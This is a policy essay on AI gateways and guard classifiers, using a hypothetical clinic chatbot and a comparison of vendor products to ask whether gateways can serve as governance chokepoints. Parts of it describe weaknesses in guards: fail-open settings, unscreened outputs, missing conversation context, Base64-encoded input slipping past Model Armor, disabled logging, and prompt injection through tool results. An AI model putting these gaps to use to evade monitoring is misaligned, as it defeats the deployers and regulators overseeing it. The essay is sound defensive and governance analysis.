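# AI gateways and guard vendors as points of control in AI governance

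## How AI gateways and guards work

An AI gateway is software or a hosted service that sits between an organisation's applications and the AI models they use. It logs each request and routes it to a model, and it can limit or refuse requests. A guard is a classifier or rule set that inspects a prompt, a response or an AI agent's proposed action, then allows, changes or blocks it. Some organisations write their own guards and others buy them from vendors. The market is crowded. In November 2026, the online directory Agent Security Index listed 102 tools for securing AI agents, 28 of which belonged to a company that a larger one had bought or already owned.

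People who work on AI governance care about this layer because a company that handles the prompts and answers of many other organisations looks like a convenient place to enforce rules about what people may do with AI. It would be just as convenient for a government that wanted to suppress something, or for a vendor that wanted to impose its own ideas about what people should ask. How realistic these uses are depends mainly on who sets the rules at each point in the technology and who can turn them off.

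*What is an AI gateway?*, by IBM staff writer Chrystal China, gives the usual reasons for buying one: a firm that uses several models gets one connection to maintain instead of many, a running count of what each team spends, a filter that strips out personal data before it leaves the organisation, and a log to show auditors. IBM is a supplier, and the article offers no evidence for its promises of faster innovation and better security. The features do exist, though, and the product manuals describe them in detail.

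### One question through a clinic's chatbot

An imaginary clinic offers patients a chatbot for questions about their medicines. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that offers an AI application to users. It rents its model from a model provider and has bought a gateway and a guard. A patient types her name and date of birth, then writes, "I forgot my methotrexate on Monday. Should I take two today?" People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them.

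The clinic's application receives the message and adds standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps the patient's prescription list. It then sends everything to the gateway's address instead of the model provider's. The message passes through the gateway only because the application uses that address. NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM*, a guard vendor's guide to working with the open-source gateway of that name, warns that traffic sent directly to a provider bypasses the guard.

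The gateway then checks who sent the request, usually by a key, which is a secret string that the clinic issued to the chatbot. The key identifies the chatbot, not the patient. In LiteLLM, an administrator can give an application's keys a budget, a rate limit and a list of permitted models. If the chatbot has used up its budget, the gateway can reject the request before anything examines its text. Otherwise the gateway picks a model, converts the request into the format that the model's provider expects and writes a log entry.

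Before forwarding the request, the gateway calls the input guard. The clinic wants the guard to remove the patient's name and date of birth and to catch prompt injection, which is text written to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. LiteLLM's *Pillar Security*, a guide to connecting one particular guard, describes a mode that runs the guard before the model call and another that runs it in parallel. The parallel mode saves time, but the model provider already has the patient's name by the time the guard finds it.

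The model now writes its answer. The provider may run its own checks at this stage, and the model may refuse. Suppose neither happens, and the model wrongly tells the patient to take one tablet a day until she has caught up.

The output guard will very likely let this answer through. The thirteen categories in OpenAI's *Moderation*, the manual for a widely available free guard, cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not wrong doses. The answer is also polite and on topic. To catch the mistake, the clinic would need its own rule, perhaps one that blocks any answer pairing methotrexate with a daily schedule. Vendors allow for such rules. Lakera, a guard vendor now owned by the security company Check Point, lets customers describe in plain language what they want to detect.

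A deployment may have no output guard. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* recommends screening after the model has answered and before the user sees the answer, with input screening optional. But in the open-source gateway Apache APISIX, the Lakera integration scans only the input by default. A clinic that kept that default would send every answer to patients without screening it.

Chatbots also tend to display answers word by word, so an output guard has to judge unfinished sentences. In an example from Lakera, a person writes that in their spare time "I like to kill", which triggers a flag before the next few words show that they mean killing time with video games. The clinic can hold text back until the guard has checked it, which is slower, or show it immediately and remove it if the guard flags it.

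The gateway handles identity, spending, routing and records, while the guard checks content. They often come from different companies. LiteLLM, for example, lists about fifty plug-in guards and related tools, including those of Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Lakera. Some products combine the two. When they are separate, the connection between them can fail. Several of the plug-ins offer a "fail-open" option, which lets requests continue unchecked when the guard does not respond. A clinic might reasonably prefer this to having its chatbot stop working, but it should be aware that it has chosen this option.

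### When the chatbot can act

Now suppose the clinic upgrades the chatbot to an agent that can look up prescriptions and order refills. The model still only produces text. To order a refill, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and gives its arguments (here, methotrexate, 10 mg, daily). Other software carries out the request.

A gateway can also control which tools an agent uses. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, who work for vendors in this field, describe how in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). MCP is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The gateway keeps a list of approved tools. If the agent calls a tool that is not on the list, the gateway returns a "tool unavailable" message, passes on no data, and notifies an administrator, who can approve or reject the tool. The list matters because most agent software picks up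 new tools automatically. If the pharmacy's system added a tool for changing doses in its next update, the clinic's agent would acquire it without anyone at the clinic agreeing to it.

For an approved tool, the guard can inspect the arguments. The clinic's methotrexate rule is much easier to write here, because "daily" is in a labelled field instead of somewhere in a paragraph. If the call passes, the pharmacy system acts on it and sends back a result. That result also needs checking, since it may contain text that someone planted to steer the model. Lakera treats tool results as untrusted and screens tool calls as the agent's actions, but treats the deployer's system prompt as trusted and does not screen it. OpenAI's moderation covers arguments and results but not tool names or descriptions, which Errico and colleagues identify as another place to hide instructions.

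They also want to log every action with the user, the time, the session, the original prompt, the tool, its arguments and the full response. For the clinic, the log would record who ordered what and why. It would also contain detailed information about patients' health, although the authors would store personal data only in redacted form.

### From score to action

Most guards that judge content work in a similar way. Someone defines categories of content, and a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, reads the text and gives it a confidence score for each category. The operator sets a threshold, and the guard acts when a score meets or exceeds it.

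In an example from OpenAI, the classifier scores a still from a war film 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. An operator who set the threshold at 0.5 would flag the image for violence only. With the same classifier, a threshold of 0.3 would flag the same image in both categories, and a threshold of 0.9 would flag it in neither.

The classifier learns to assign scores from its training data, so whoever supplies that data decides what the categories mean. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes training data that combines real-world data with identities removed, expert labels and synthetic examples. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts from a written set of rules called a constitution. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, to make its biology filter block less, Anthropic rewrote those rules, produced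 new training data from them and retrained the classifier.

A score of this kind measures how likely text is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of "The robot punched me", which may score higher than "The robot slashed me up" although the second sentence describes something worse. The filters it describes block on probability alone. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a version for business customers that adds a severity score and uses both scores by default. Neither version would help much with methotrexate, where the harm is severe but the text resembles none of the categories.

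The same Google Cloud manual illustrates a strict threshold with an example in which Gemini, instructed to be as mean as possible, writes five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter rates the result 0.72 for harassment, a medium probability, and blocks it because the example uses the strictest setting. The most lenient active setting would have let the joke through. Blocking legitimate use like this is called over-blocking, while letting harmful use through is called under-blocking. Making a threshold stricter increases over-blocking and reduces under-blocking, and loosening it has the opposite effect.

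Many products replace the raw number with a few named levels, but the same name can mean opposite things in different products. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the manual for the guard in Amazon's cloud, defines "High" as the strictest strength, which blocks even content that the classifier considers harmful with low confidence. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, which covers Google's standalone guard, defines "High" as the most lenient level, which blocks only near-certain violations. A clinic that copied its settings from one to the other would get roughly the reverse of what it had. Lakera's *Policies* uses L1 to L4 instead and describes L4, the default, as "Paranoid".

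An organisation can choose what happens when content crosses the threshold. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes blocking, masking (a tag such as {NAME} replaces the patient's name) and a detect mode that only reports. LiteLLM can reroute a request that contains sensitive data to a model on the organisation's own premises. An application can also escalate, for instance by passing the conversation to a person, which may be the most useful option for the clinic. "How many of these tablets would be dangerous?" might come from a careful parent or from someone in crisis, and if the threshold is low, calling a nurse does much less damage than ending the conversation.

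### Four places to enforce a rule

The clinic's request can run into a rule in four places, and different people control each of them.

| Place | Who writes the policy | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | The developer, through training | Nobody at the clinic while it rents the model as it stands; anyone who can retrain it |
| At the model provider | The provider, sometimes with settings for customers | The provider; customers control only the adjustable part |
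| At a third-party gateway or guard | The vendor defines the standard categories; the clinic selects them, sets thresholds and may add rules | The clinic's administrators; the vendor, by changing or withdrawing the service |
| In the deployer's own software | The clinic | The clinic's developers |

Rules inside the model are tendencies to refuse certain requests, which it learned in training. They apply wherever the model runs. However, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI while it is in use, concludes that fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, removes the controls inside a model, while controls outside it can persist. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. If the clinic ran one on its own machines (self-hosting), no provider's checks would apply.

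Anthropic is the most forceful current example of control at the provider. Its *Handle streaming refusals* labels the classifiers that interrupt an answer "Always on" and distinguishes their refusals from the model's own. A classifier refusal arrives with a machine-readable code and a category such as "cyber", while the model's own refusal is ordinary text. The coded refusal arrives as a successful response, not an error, so a clinic that monitored only its error rate would not notice that patients were getting no answer.

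Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* adds that the classifiers on its Fable 5 and 5.1 models check every user request, along with the files and search results the model reads. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request normally goes to a less capable Claude model. Customers who build on the API, the interface for other companies' software, have to set up that fallback themselves.

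Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 it loosened the classifier but kept toxicology restricted. In Anthropic's own tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, and the company told users to expect fewer interruptions on symptoms and lab results. If the clinic's medication chatbot had run on Fable 5, it could have behaved differently in September than in July without anyone at the clinic changing a setting. The clinic could not have turned the filter off, although Anthropic runs verification programmes that give vetted professionals looser safeguards.

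A provider also doesn't have to tell customers when it intervenes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, after criticism, Anthropic agreed to make visible a Fable 5 safeguard against using the model for frontier AI development. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, and API customers would get a reason.

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections that customers cannot disable, which cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Customers can adjust a second set of filters, which have been off by default since Gemini 2.5. Google says the model is safe enough without them. A clinic that left the settings unchanged would be relying on the model's training and the built-in protections.

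A third-party guard gives the customer's administrators much more control, and a single setting can turn off enforcement. In Lakera's Detect mode, the "flagged" field is false in every response, whatever the detectors found, so the customer can suspend enforcement without changing any code.

"The customer" may also be several people who disagree. Since 2025 a company's administrators have been able to make Amazon's cloud reject any request that does not carry a specified guardrail, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025). A year later, AWS also let a central security team impose one guardrail on every account in the organisation (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). If the clinic belonged to a hospital group, head office could set the minimum and the chatbot's developers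 could only add to it. Model Armor has similar minimums, called floor settings, but Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes an option to disable the ones a project inherits.

The deployer's own software usually controls whether content is blocked, even when an outside service evaluates it. OpenAI advises developers to treat moderation scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. Lakera returns a flag, and the customer's application or gateway determines what happens next. Google Cloud states that Model Armor returns a verdict and that the calling service is responsible for blocking. A guard vendor could therefore flag the methotrexate answer correctly, and the patient could still receive it if the clinic's software had no code to act on the flag.

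### Seven products side by side

| Product | What it returns | What the customer controls | What the customer cannot turn off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: Bedrock Guardrails | The answer, a masked answer or a "blocked" message | Categories, strength, action | Automatic updates to the filters |
| OpenAI: Moderation API | Thirteen scores and a flag | Whether to call it, and everything after the score | Nothing |
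| Google: Gemini API filters | The answer, or an error with a reason | Five categories, from "off" to "block most" | Core protections |
| Google Cloud: Model Armor | A verdict and details of the filters that fired | Categories, confidence level, inspect only or block | The filter for child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic: server-side classifiers | A refusal code and category | Which model to fall back to | The classifiers |
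| Lakera: Guard | A true-or-false flag | Detectors, sensitivity, Detect or Enforce mode | Nothing |
| LiteLLM: open-source gateway | The model's answer, or the guard's block | Which guards run, when, and for which keys | Nothing |

Bedrock Guardrails comes closest to running every check in one service. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, it checks the input against all the customer's policies at once and discards the model call if the input violates any of them. It then checks the answer and replaces it with a prepared message if necessary. Customers can also call it separately for self-hosted models and models outside Amazon's cloud. Its content filters do not check the model's reasoning, the working text that some models produce before they answer, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*.

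Model Armor checks each prompt and each response without considering the rest of the conversation. If a patient wrote in one message that life was not worth living and in the next asked how many tablets were safe, Model Armor would judge the second message without the first. Lakera accepts earlier messages as context but screens only the latest exchange. Model Armor also does not decode text in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, so an encoded request would reach the model without a proper check.

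An administrator can weaken the gateway as easily as the guard. LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* describes how administrators can set guardrails for each key and turn off all logging for a chosen team. It presents turning off logging as a way to comply with European data protection law. A clinic could reasonably do so for that reason, but an auditor would then have no logs from that team to review.

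Vendors publish performance figures in their marketing, but outsiders cannot yet check them. AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content but does not name a test. Lakera reports that its customers typically see false alarm rates below 0.5% once it has tuned the system to their traffic.

The companies also differ on whether a guard stays the same after a customer has tested it. Amazon updates its filter models automatically and recommends that customers keep testing. OpenAI plans continuous upgrades and warns that customers may need to recalibrate thresholds based on its scores. Google Cloud does not change the configurable filters for a model version after releasing it. With Amazon's or OpenAI's guard, the clinic could choose a threshold in March and record it in its safety file, but by autumn the same threshold could block different messages.

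## What makes a chokepoint, and whether AI gateways are one

The clinic's guard is useful to the clinic even though the clinic can switch it off. A government that wanted to control what people do with AI would need something much harder to get around. The usual word for such a place is chokepoint. Limn's *Strangling the Internet*, an essay on undersea cables, describes a chokepoint as a narrow corridor where someone could stop movement "with very little effort". That is loose enough to fit almost any large company, so it helps to break the idea into five conditions. Something is a chokepoint for an activity to the extent that:

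1. most of the traffic passes through it
2. its operator can see what passes
3. its operator can stop or change what passes
4. there are few operators
5. avoiding it is costly

AI gateways do well on two of the criteria for a chokepoint, seeing and stopping, and badly on the other three. They therefore give strong control over customers who choose to use them but weak control over everyone else.

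### Where the idea comes from

*Chokepoints*, Tusikov's 2016 book about the policing of counterfeit goods online, sorts internet companies into revenue, access and marketplace chokepoints. A website that sells fake handbags needs to take payments and be found by customers, so PayPal and Google can ruin it even though neither handles the goods. *Internet Firms as Global Regulators*, Tusikov's chapter on the same subject, calls such companies "macro-intermediaries" and describes how they moved from removing individual adverts to disabling whole websites. They did so under non-binding agreements that American, British and European officials pressed them to adopt.

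In Tusikov's cases, the chokepoint controls something the wrongdoer cannot do without, such as a counterfeit handbag seller's means of getting paid. Someone who wants to misuse AI needs a model but doesn't need a gateway.

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, examine how states use such positions against each other. They argue that global networks tend to grow lopsided, with a few hubs that have far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable institutions at home can collect information from it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. On their account, the United States and its allies can do both in financial messaging. On the internet, the United States can collect information but cannot cut other countries off, because it has no domestic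 institutions for demanding that. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more broadly, so that any "actor" can exploit its place in a network, which would include a gateway company.

Gateways are probably better suited to the panopticon effect (reading traffic) than to the chokepoint effect (blocking it), because people look for alternatives when an operator blocks things but have no reason to leave if it only reads their traffic quietly.

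Farrell and Newman were arguing against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected hubs to lose their advantage over time as rivals filled the gaps around them. Farrell and Newman seem to be right about banking. A bank can't easily leave SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, because all the other banks are on it. When SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, they had no comparable network to switch to. On this point, gateways look more like what Keohane and Nye described. An application that leaves one gateway can usually reach the same models the next day, through another gateway or directly, and it loses nothing if other customers stay.

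### How much traffic gateways carry

The industry measures traffic in tokens, the pieces of text (often a little shorter than a word) that models read and write. OpenRouter is a hosted gateway that advertises more than 500 models from over 80 providers. It processed 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). That was 37% more than in September and nearly 25 times the January figure. Much of the growth came from agents, which often resend their whole history with every step, so the count includes a lot of repeated text.

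OpenRouter handles 790 trillion tokens a month, or about 25 trillion a day. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's own API handles nearly 32 billion a minute, which is about 46 trillion a day. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion a day on customised models alone, which is more than OpenRouter's entire volume. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion a day.

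These numbers can't be added together to work out market share, because when OpenRouter passes a request to Google, both companies may count it. Lambert also calls the available measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

OpenRouter's share of the market looks different when measured by spending, but it is not much clearer. One estimate puts it at about 1% of all AI spending, but the basis for that figure is shaky. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates the company's annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026 and its fee at about 5% of what customers spend. Together, these estimates imply customer spending of about $2.8 billion a year, roughly double the amount behind the 1% figure. With the same total for the whole market, OpenRouter's share would be nearer 2%. That total also depends on whether "AI spending" means only payments for using models or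 includes chips and data centres as well.

Either way the share is small, and it has not grown nearly as fast as the token counts suggest. Between early January and mid-November, paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold, but spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price of a token fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

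A rule could cover many gateways besides OpenRouter. But the web-hosting company Vercel, which publishes the most detailed statistics on its gateway, routes only tens of trillions of tokens a month, so adding its traffic to OpenRouter's makes little difference. No one seems to have measured the combined traffic of all gateways.

Much of the remaining AI traffic never passes through an outside gateway. A company with a direct contract can send its requests straight to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even if it runs its own gateway, no third party can enforce anything there. Outside gateways have even less access to consumer apps. Google, for example, runs both the Gemini app, which has more than a billion monthly users, and the model behind it. Someone who wants help with a scam can use a chatbot like this without going through an outside gateway.

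The strongest reason for caution here is OpenRouter's growth. According to *State of AI*, a study from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenRouter had just passed a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's API was averaging 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter now handles more than half as many tokens as Google's API. These comparisons are with different companies, and neither measures market share, but a gateway growing this fast could meet the traffic condition in a few years, even though it doesn't today.

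### What operators can see and stop

A hosted gateway handles the full text of prompts and answers, and published statistics give some indication of how much its operator can learn from them. OpenRouter classifies its customers' API keys as human, mixed or agentic every month. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in June Google's models handled 57% of the tokens for personal assistants on its gateway and less than 2% of those for coding agents. Vercel publishes only anonymised totals, but producing them requires knowing something about what its customers' applications do.

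A gateway operator has a limited view of who is using a model and for what. As with the clinic's chatbot, the operator usually sees an application's key, not the person typing. If someone spreads a project over three gateways, each operator sees only part of it.

The power to stop traffic is just as real, but it works only on the traffic that arrives.

The company that sells a gateway often doesn't run it, although the argument so far assumes it does. A customer can install LiteLLM, the open-source gateway from the clinic example, on its own servers. The customer is then the operator, and the software's developers can neither read nor block its prompts. A law aimed at "gateway companies" would reach a hosted service such as OpenRouter much more easily than free software, and might well lead customers to switch to the free software.

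### Many operators and an easy way out

Gateways are not scarce. Sacra lists routing features at Vercel, the coding tool Cursor, the data company Databricks, the expense-management company Ramp and the software company Kong. Investors are still funding new entrants, including TrustedRouter, as *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, 2026) reports. Mergers could reverse this by reducing the number of operators, but they would not make it harder to leave an operator. According to Sacra, the payments company Stripe has reportedly agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, although neither company has confirmed it.

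Leaving a gateway is easy partly because gateways sell easy switching. OpenRouter advertises full compatibility with OpenAI's format, and a customer that writes its application in a common format can move to another service by changing an address and a key. The customer would still have to recreate its budgets, logs and guard settings, which might take the clinic a few days. Customers are also used to moving between models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* finds that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average.

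Self-hosting is the more serious way out. It weakens the "few operators" condition because everyone who downloads an open-weight model becomes an operator, so there is no longer a short list of companies to regulate. It also makes avoidance easier, since the user gives up only the difference between the best hosted model and the best downloadable one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts that difference at about four months of progress, which is too little to matter for many kinds of misuse. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and has reason to favor a small gap, but the figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, and Mozilla's own calculation from different data gives 4.4 months.

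Self-hosting the largest open-weight models takes expensive machines and someone who can keep them running, which puts it beyond most individuals, but smaller models run on a good laptop. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that some legitimate security work has already moved to self-hosted models because of strict filters at model providers.

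News stories about the rise of open-weight models often rely on data from Vercel's gateway. Vercel reported that these models accounted for 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* gives 36% for July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives 56% for August, and by mid-October heise online (2026) reported that the share had passed 70% for the first time. Their share of spending was far lower, at under 4% in June, nearly 9% in July and 14% in August, because people use cheap models for bulk work and more expensive ones for difficult jobs.

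Open-weight models' share of tokens has also grown on other gateways, though from different starting points. At Databricks, it rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake (2026) in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*. On OpenRouter, it reached 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified, according to the investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

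These figures count only traffic that went through a gateway, so they don't measure how much use escapes control. Vercel's token shares count only four Chinese labs (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) serving their own models. Those models are hosted by a provider, and a guard could inspect every request. The index would not count a customer who downloaded DeepSeek's model and ran it on their own hardware.

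The figures do show that a large share of customers' work now runs on models they could take elsewhere. If a gateway became too strict, many customers could drop it and keep the same model. Two years ago, leaving usually meant accepting a much worse model.

### Inside one company

By contrast, the gateway is a good chokepoint on all five conditions when the clinic's hospital group uses it to control its own staff. The IT department can block direct connections to model providers, which makes the gateway the only route to them from the network. It can also read the logs, cancel keys and, with the central guardrails that Amazon's cloud offers, impose one policy on every team. There is only one operator. A nurse could still use a chatbot on a personal phone, but would have to copy patient data by hand and might lose their job for it.

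Many organisations have something like this already. Databricks bases its AI Index on traffic from thousands of enterprises that use its gateway.

These thousands of small chokepoints do not add up to a large one. A rule imposed on Databricks would reach many companies at once, but each company's gateway works because the company also controls the network, accounts and salaries of the people who use it. A government has no such control over a stranger with a rented server. Gateways are therefore a poor way to catch people who are trying to evade the rules and have no employer watching them. They can help enforce rules on organisations that would mostly obey them anyway, such as hospitals and banks, and those rules may be worth having.

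### A thousand attempts at misuse

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse AI, 600 using hosted models and 400 using self-hosted ones. If 300 of the 600 pass through a gateway that a new rule covers, and 200 of those 300 could easily move elsewhere, the rule can reach only 100 of the original 1,000 attempts.

The calculation is 1,000 × 60% hosted × 50% covered × 33% unable to move cheaply ≈ 100. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

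| Assumption | Hosted | Through a covered gateway | Could move cheaply | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 600 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Only 40% use hosted models | 400 | 200 | 133 | 67 |
| The rule covers 90% of hosted use | 600 | 540 | 360 | 180 |
| The rule covers 10% of hosted use | 600 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Only a third could move cheaply | 600 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 90% could move cheaply | 600 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
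| 40% hosted, 10% covered, 90% could move | 400 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

Because the percentages are multiplied, a single low one makes the result low. The starting case probably overstates coverage. It assumes coverage of half of hosted use, which is far more than the traffic figures support. For outside gateways today, 10% may be closer, although misuse may not follow the same pattern as ordinary traffic.

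A guard may also not stop every attempt within reach. If it caught 80% of what it saw, it would stop 80 of the 100. The people who move first are likely to be the most skilled and determined, so the attempts left behind may be less dangerous. On the other hand, some of the 200 wouldn't move, since plenty of people give up at a small obstacle even when there is a way around it.

Some of the others would switch to a gateway that the rule doesn't cover, though a broader rule could include it. Some would sign up directly with a model provider and still face that provider's filters. Only those who self-host would avoid all outside filters.

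Extending the rule to model providers would therefore do much more than adding further gateways. The rule would then cover all 600 attempts on hosted models, and people could avoid it only by self-hosting. If a third of them could do that, the rule would cover 400 attempts instead of 100.

### Chips, cloud computing and app stores

Governments have other places to apply pressure, and some of them meet the conditions that gateways fail.

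| Condition | AI gateways | Advanced AI chips | Cloud computing | App stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most traffic passes | No | Yes, for large models | Much of it | Most phone apps, but no websites |
| The operator can see it | Yes, if it hosts the gateway | Hardly at all after the sale | Who the customer is and how much computing it uses, but usually not the content | The app, but not the conversations |
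| The operator can act | On each request | By refusing to sell | By closing an account | By removing an app |
| Few operators | No | Yes | A few very large ones and many small ones | Two in most countries |
| Costly to avoid | No | Very, for large models | Moderately | Not if a website does the same job |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to a chokepoint. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced designs. Nobody can quickly build a substitute for this supply chain. But chip sellers learn almost nothing about how buyers use the chips. Export controls can limit how much AI a country has, but they can't help determine whether a question comes from a pharmacist or a poisoner.

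A gateway's operator, by contrast, could apply a rule as specific as "no daily methotrexate" to each message, but only while customers choose to send their messages through the gateway.

Cloud companies sit somewhere between the two. Many people who leave a gateway to run their own model will rent machines from a cloud company, and so move from one company's control to another's. A cloud company can check its customers' identities and notice when they use unusually large amounts of computing, but it can't tell what a model is being asked without inspecting data that customers expect it to leave alone. People can also run a small model on a laptop without using the cloud.

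Apple and Google run the two app stores that matter in most countries, which makes app stores look powerful. Either company could remove a chatbot that undresses people in photographs, and most phone users would lose the app that day, but the same service could carry on in the browser.

Model providers also belong in this comparison, and a government has already used one as a chokepoint. Vercel records that a US export-control directive covering Claude Fable 5 took effect on June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release. Anthropic suspended access to comply, and the model stayed offline until July 1. The government could cut off access without any gateway's help because Anthropic controlled the model and users couldn't download it. Users still had other models, and traffic on Vercel's gateway grew by 29% that month.

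## The case for enlisting gateways and guard vendors in oversight

Governments might have good reason to regulate gateways even though determined people can avoid them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments already use private companies as intermediaries in other industries. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. Banks keep records and act against money laundering. Some criminals get through anyway, but hardly anyone thinks airlines should stop checking passengers because of that.

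Lawyers call this third-party enforcement, which means making someone other than the wrongdoer responsible for preventing the wrong. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they neither committed nor mainly profited from, but could have prevented. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He defines a gatekeeper as a private party who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. If a company needs an auditor's signature to sell shares, for example, the auditor can stop a fraud by refusing to sign.

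### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman saw gatekeepers as a potentially expensive supplement to punishing wrongdoers, so he set four conditions for using them. A London School of Economics blog post restates the conditions for internet companies and argues that lawmakers who don't apply them burden companies and users for no apparent reason. The table pairs each condition with the matching premise in an argument for regulating gateways and guard vendors.

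| | Kraakman's condition | Premise for gateways and guards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties on wrongdoers do not deter enough of the misconduct | Punishing people who misuse AI, and deployers who let them, leaves too much harm |
| 2 | The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it | Vendors will be less strict than the public would want |
| 3 | The gatekeeper can prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has | Gateways and guards can stop a useful share of the harm |
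| 4 | The law can get the gatekeeper to act at reasonable cost | The duties would cost less than the harm they prevent, counting lost privacy |

Premise 3 is weaker than Kraakman's condition, because no gateway could meet the original. The argument needs all four premises, but they don't have to hold for every kind of harm. They could all be true of dangerous medical advice and false of biological weapons.

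### Premise 1: penalties on wrongdoers are not enough

MacCarthy (2010), writing about payment companies, reports that scholars who favour placing duties on intermediaries usually argue that governments can't easily find wrongdoers on the internet, but intermediaries can, because they can monitor their own systems. An intermediary in this position is the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

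Gateway operators can stop some AI misuse without identifying the person responsible. Someone who steals an API key and uses it to write scam emails may live abroad under a false name, and the police may never find them. But if a key normally used for forty requests a day is suddenly used for forty thousand, the gateway operator can see the increase and cancel the key.

But the clinic from the earlier example has an address, a licence and an insurer, and a regulator that can punish it directly doesn't obviously need the gateway's help. People whom penalties can't reach would often also avoid a gateway, for instance by self-hosting, so Premise 1 tends to be true where the gateway has least control. This objection is largely right, and it rules out the most ambitious versions of the proposal, such as relying on gateways to stop a competent terrorist.

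Gateways and guard vendors could still be used against people who abuse someone else's hosted application, such as a thief with a stolen key. They could also help honest deployers who make mistakes. If a clinic's application gives a patient the wrong advice about tablets, a fine comes only after the patient has taken them. A small clinic may employ nobody who could write a rule to catch that answer, but a vendor that serves four hundred clinics can write it once for all of them.

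Governments with no large AI developers to regulate have a further reason to enlist gateways. Ansari notes in the survey of ways to govern AI in use that much of the world's computing sits in a few countries, so the others can mostly only govern how people use models. Such a government might have no practical way to fine a foreign developer, but it could require its hospitals to buy from gateways that accept its rules.

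### Premise 2: vendors have too little reason to be strict

The deployer pays the guard vendor, but the public bears much of the harm. How much this matters depends on who is harmed.

A clinic will pay for a guard that stops people from tricking its AI agent into leaking patient records, because a leak hurts the clinic too. But if a debt-collection firm uses AI to write threatening messages, the recipients suffer and the firm may collect more money. The firm would prefer a guard that protects its own data and ignores the threats. Vendors also hear more about wrongly blocked messages than about missed threats, because paying customers complain the same day, while the people who receive the threats have probably never heard of the vendor.

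Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, describes the same weakness in lawyers, investment banks and accountants, who depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor. Spier and Van Loo (2025) find a related problem in online platforms, which can have financial incentives to allow bad actors. They also think automated monitoring has made prevention more feasible, and conclude that a broad liability shield for platforms is no longer economically justified.

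Reputation gives guard vendors some reason to be careful, because security companies sell trust and one scandal could drive away many customers. But the pressure is probably weaker than it is for model providers, which have sometimes been stricter than the public wanted, as Anthropic was with Fable 5's original biology filter. Anthropic would be the obvious company to blame if its own model helped someone make a weapon, while a guard vendor would be one of several companies involved in an incident, and probably the least famous. Reputation also works badly when buyers can't tell a good guard from a bad one, and they currently have little to go on except the vendors' own figures.

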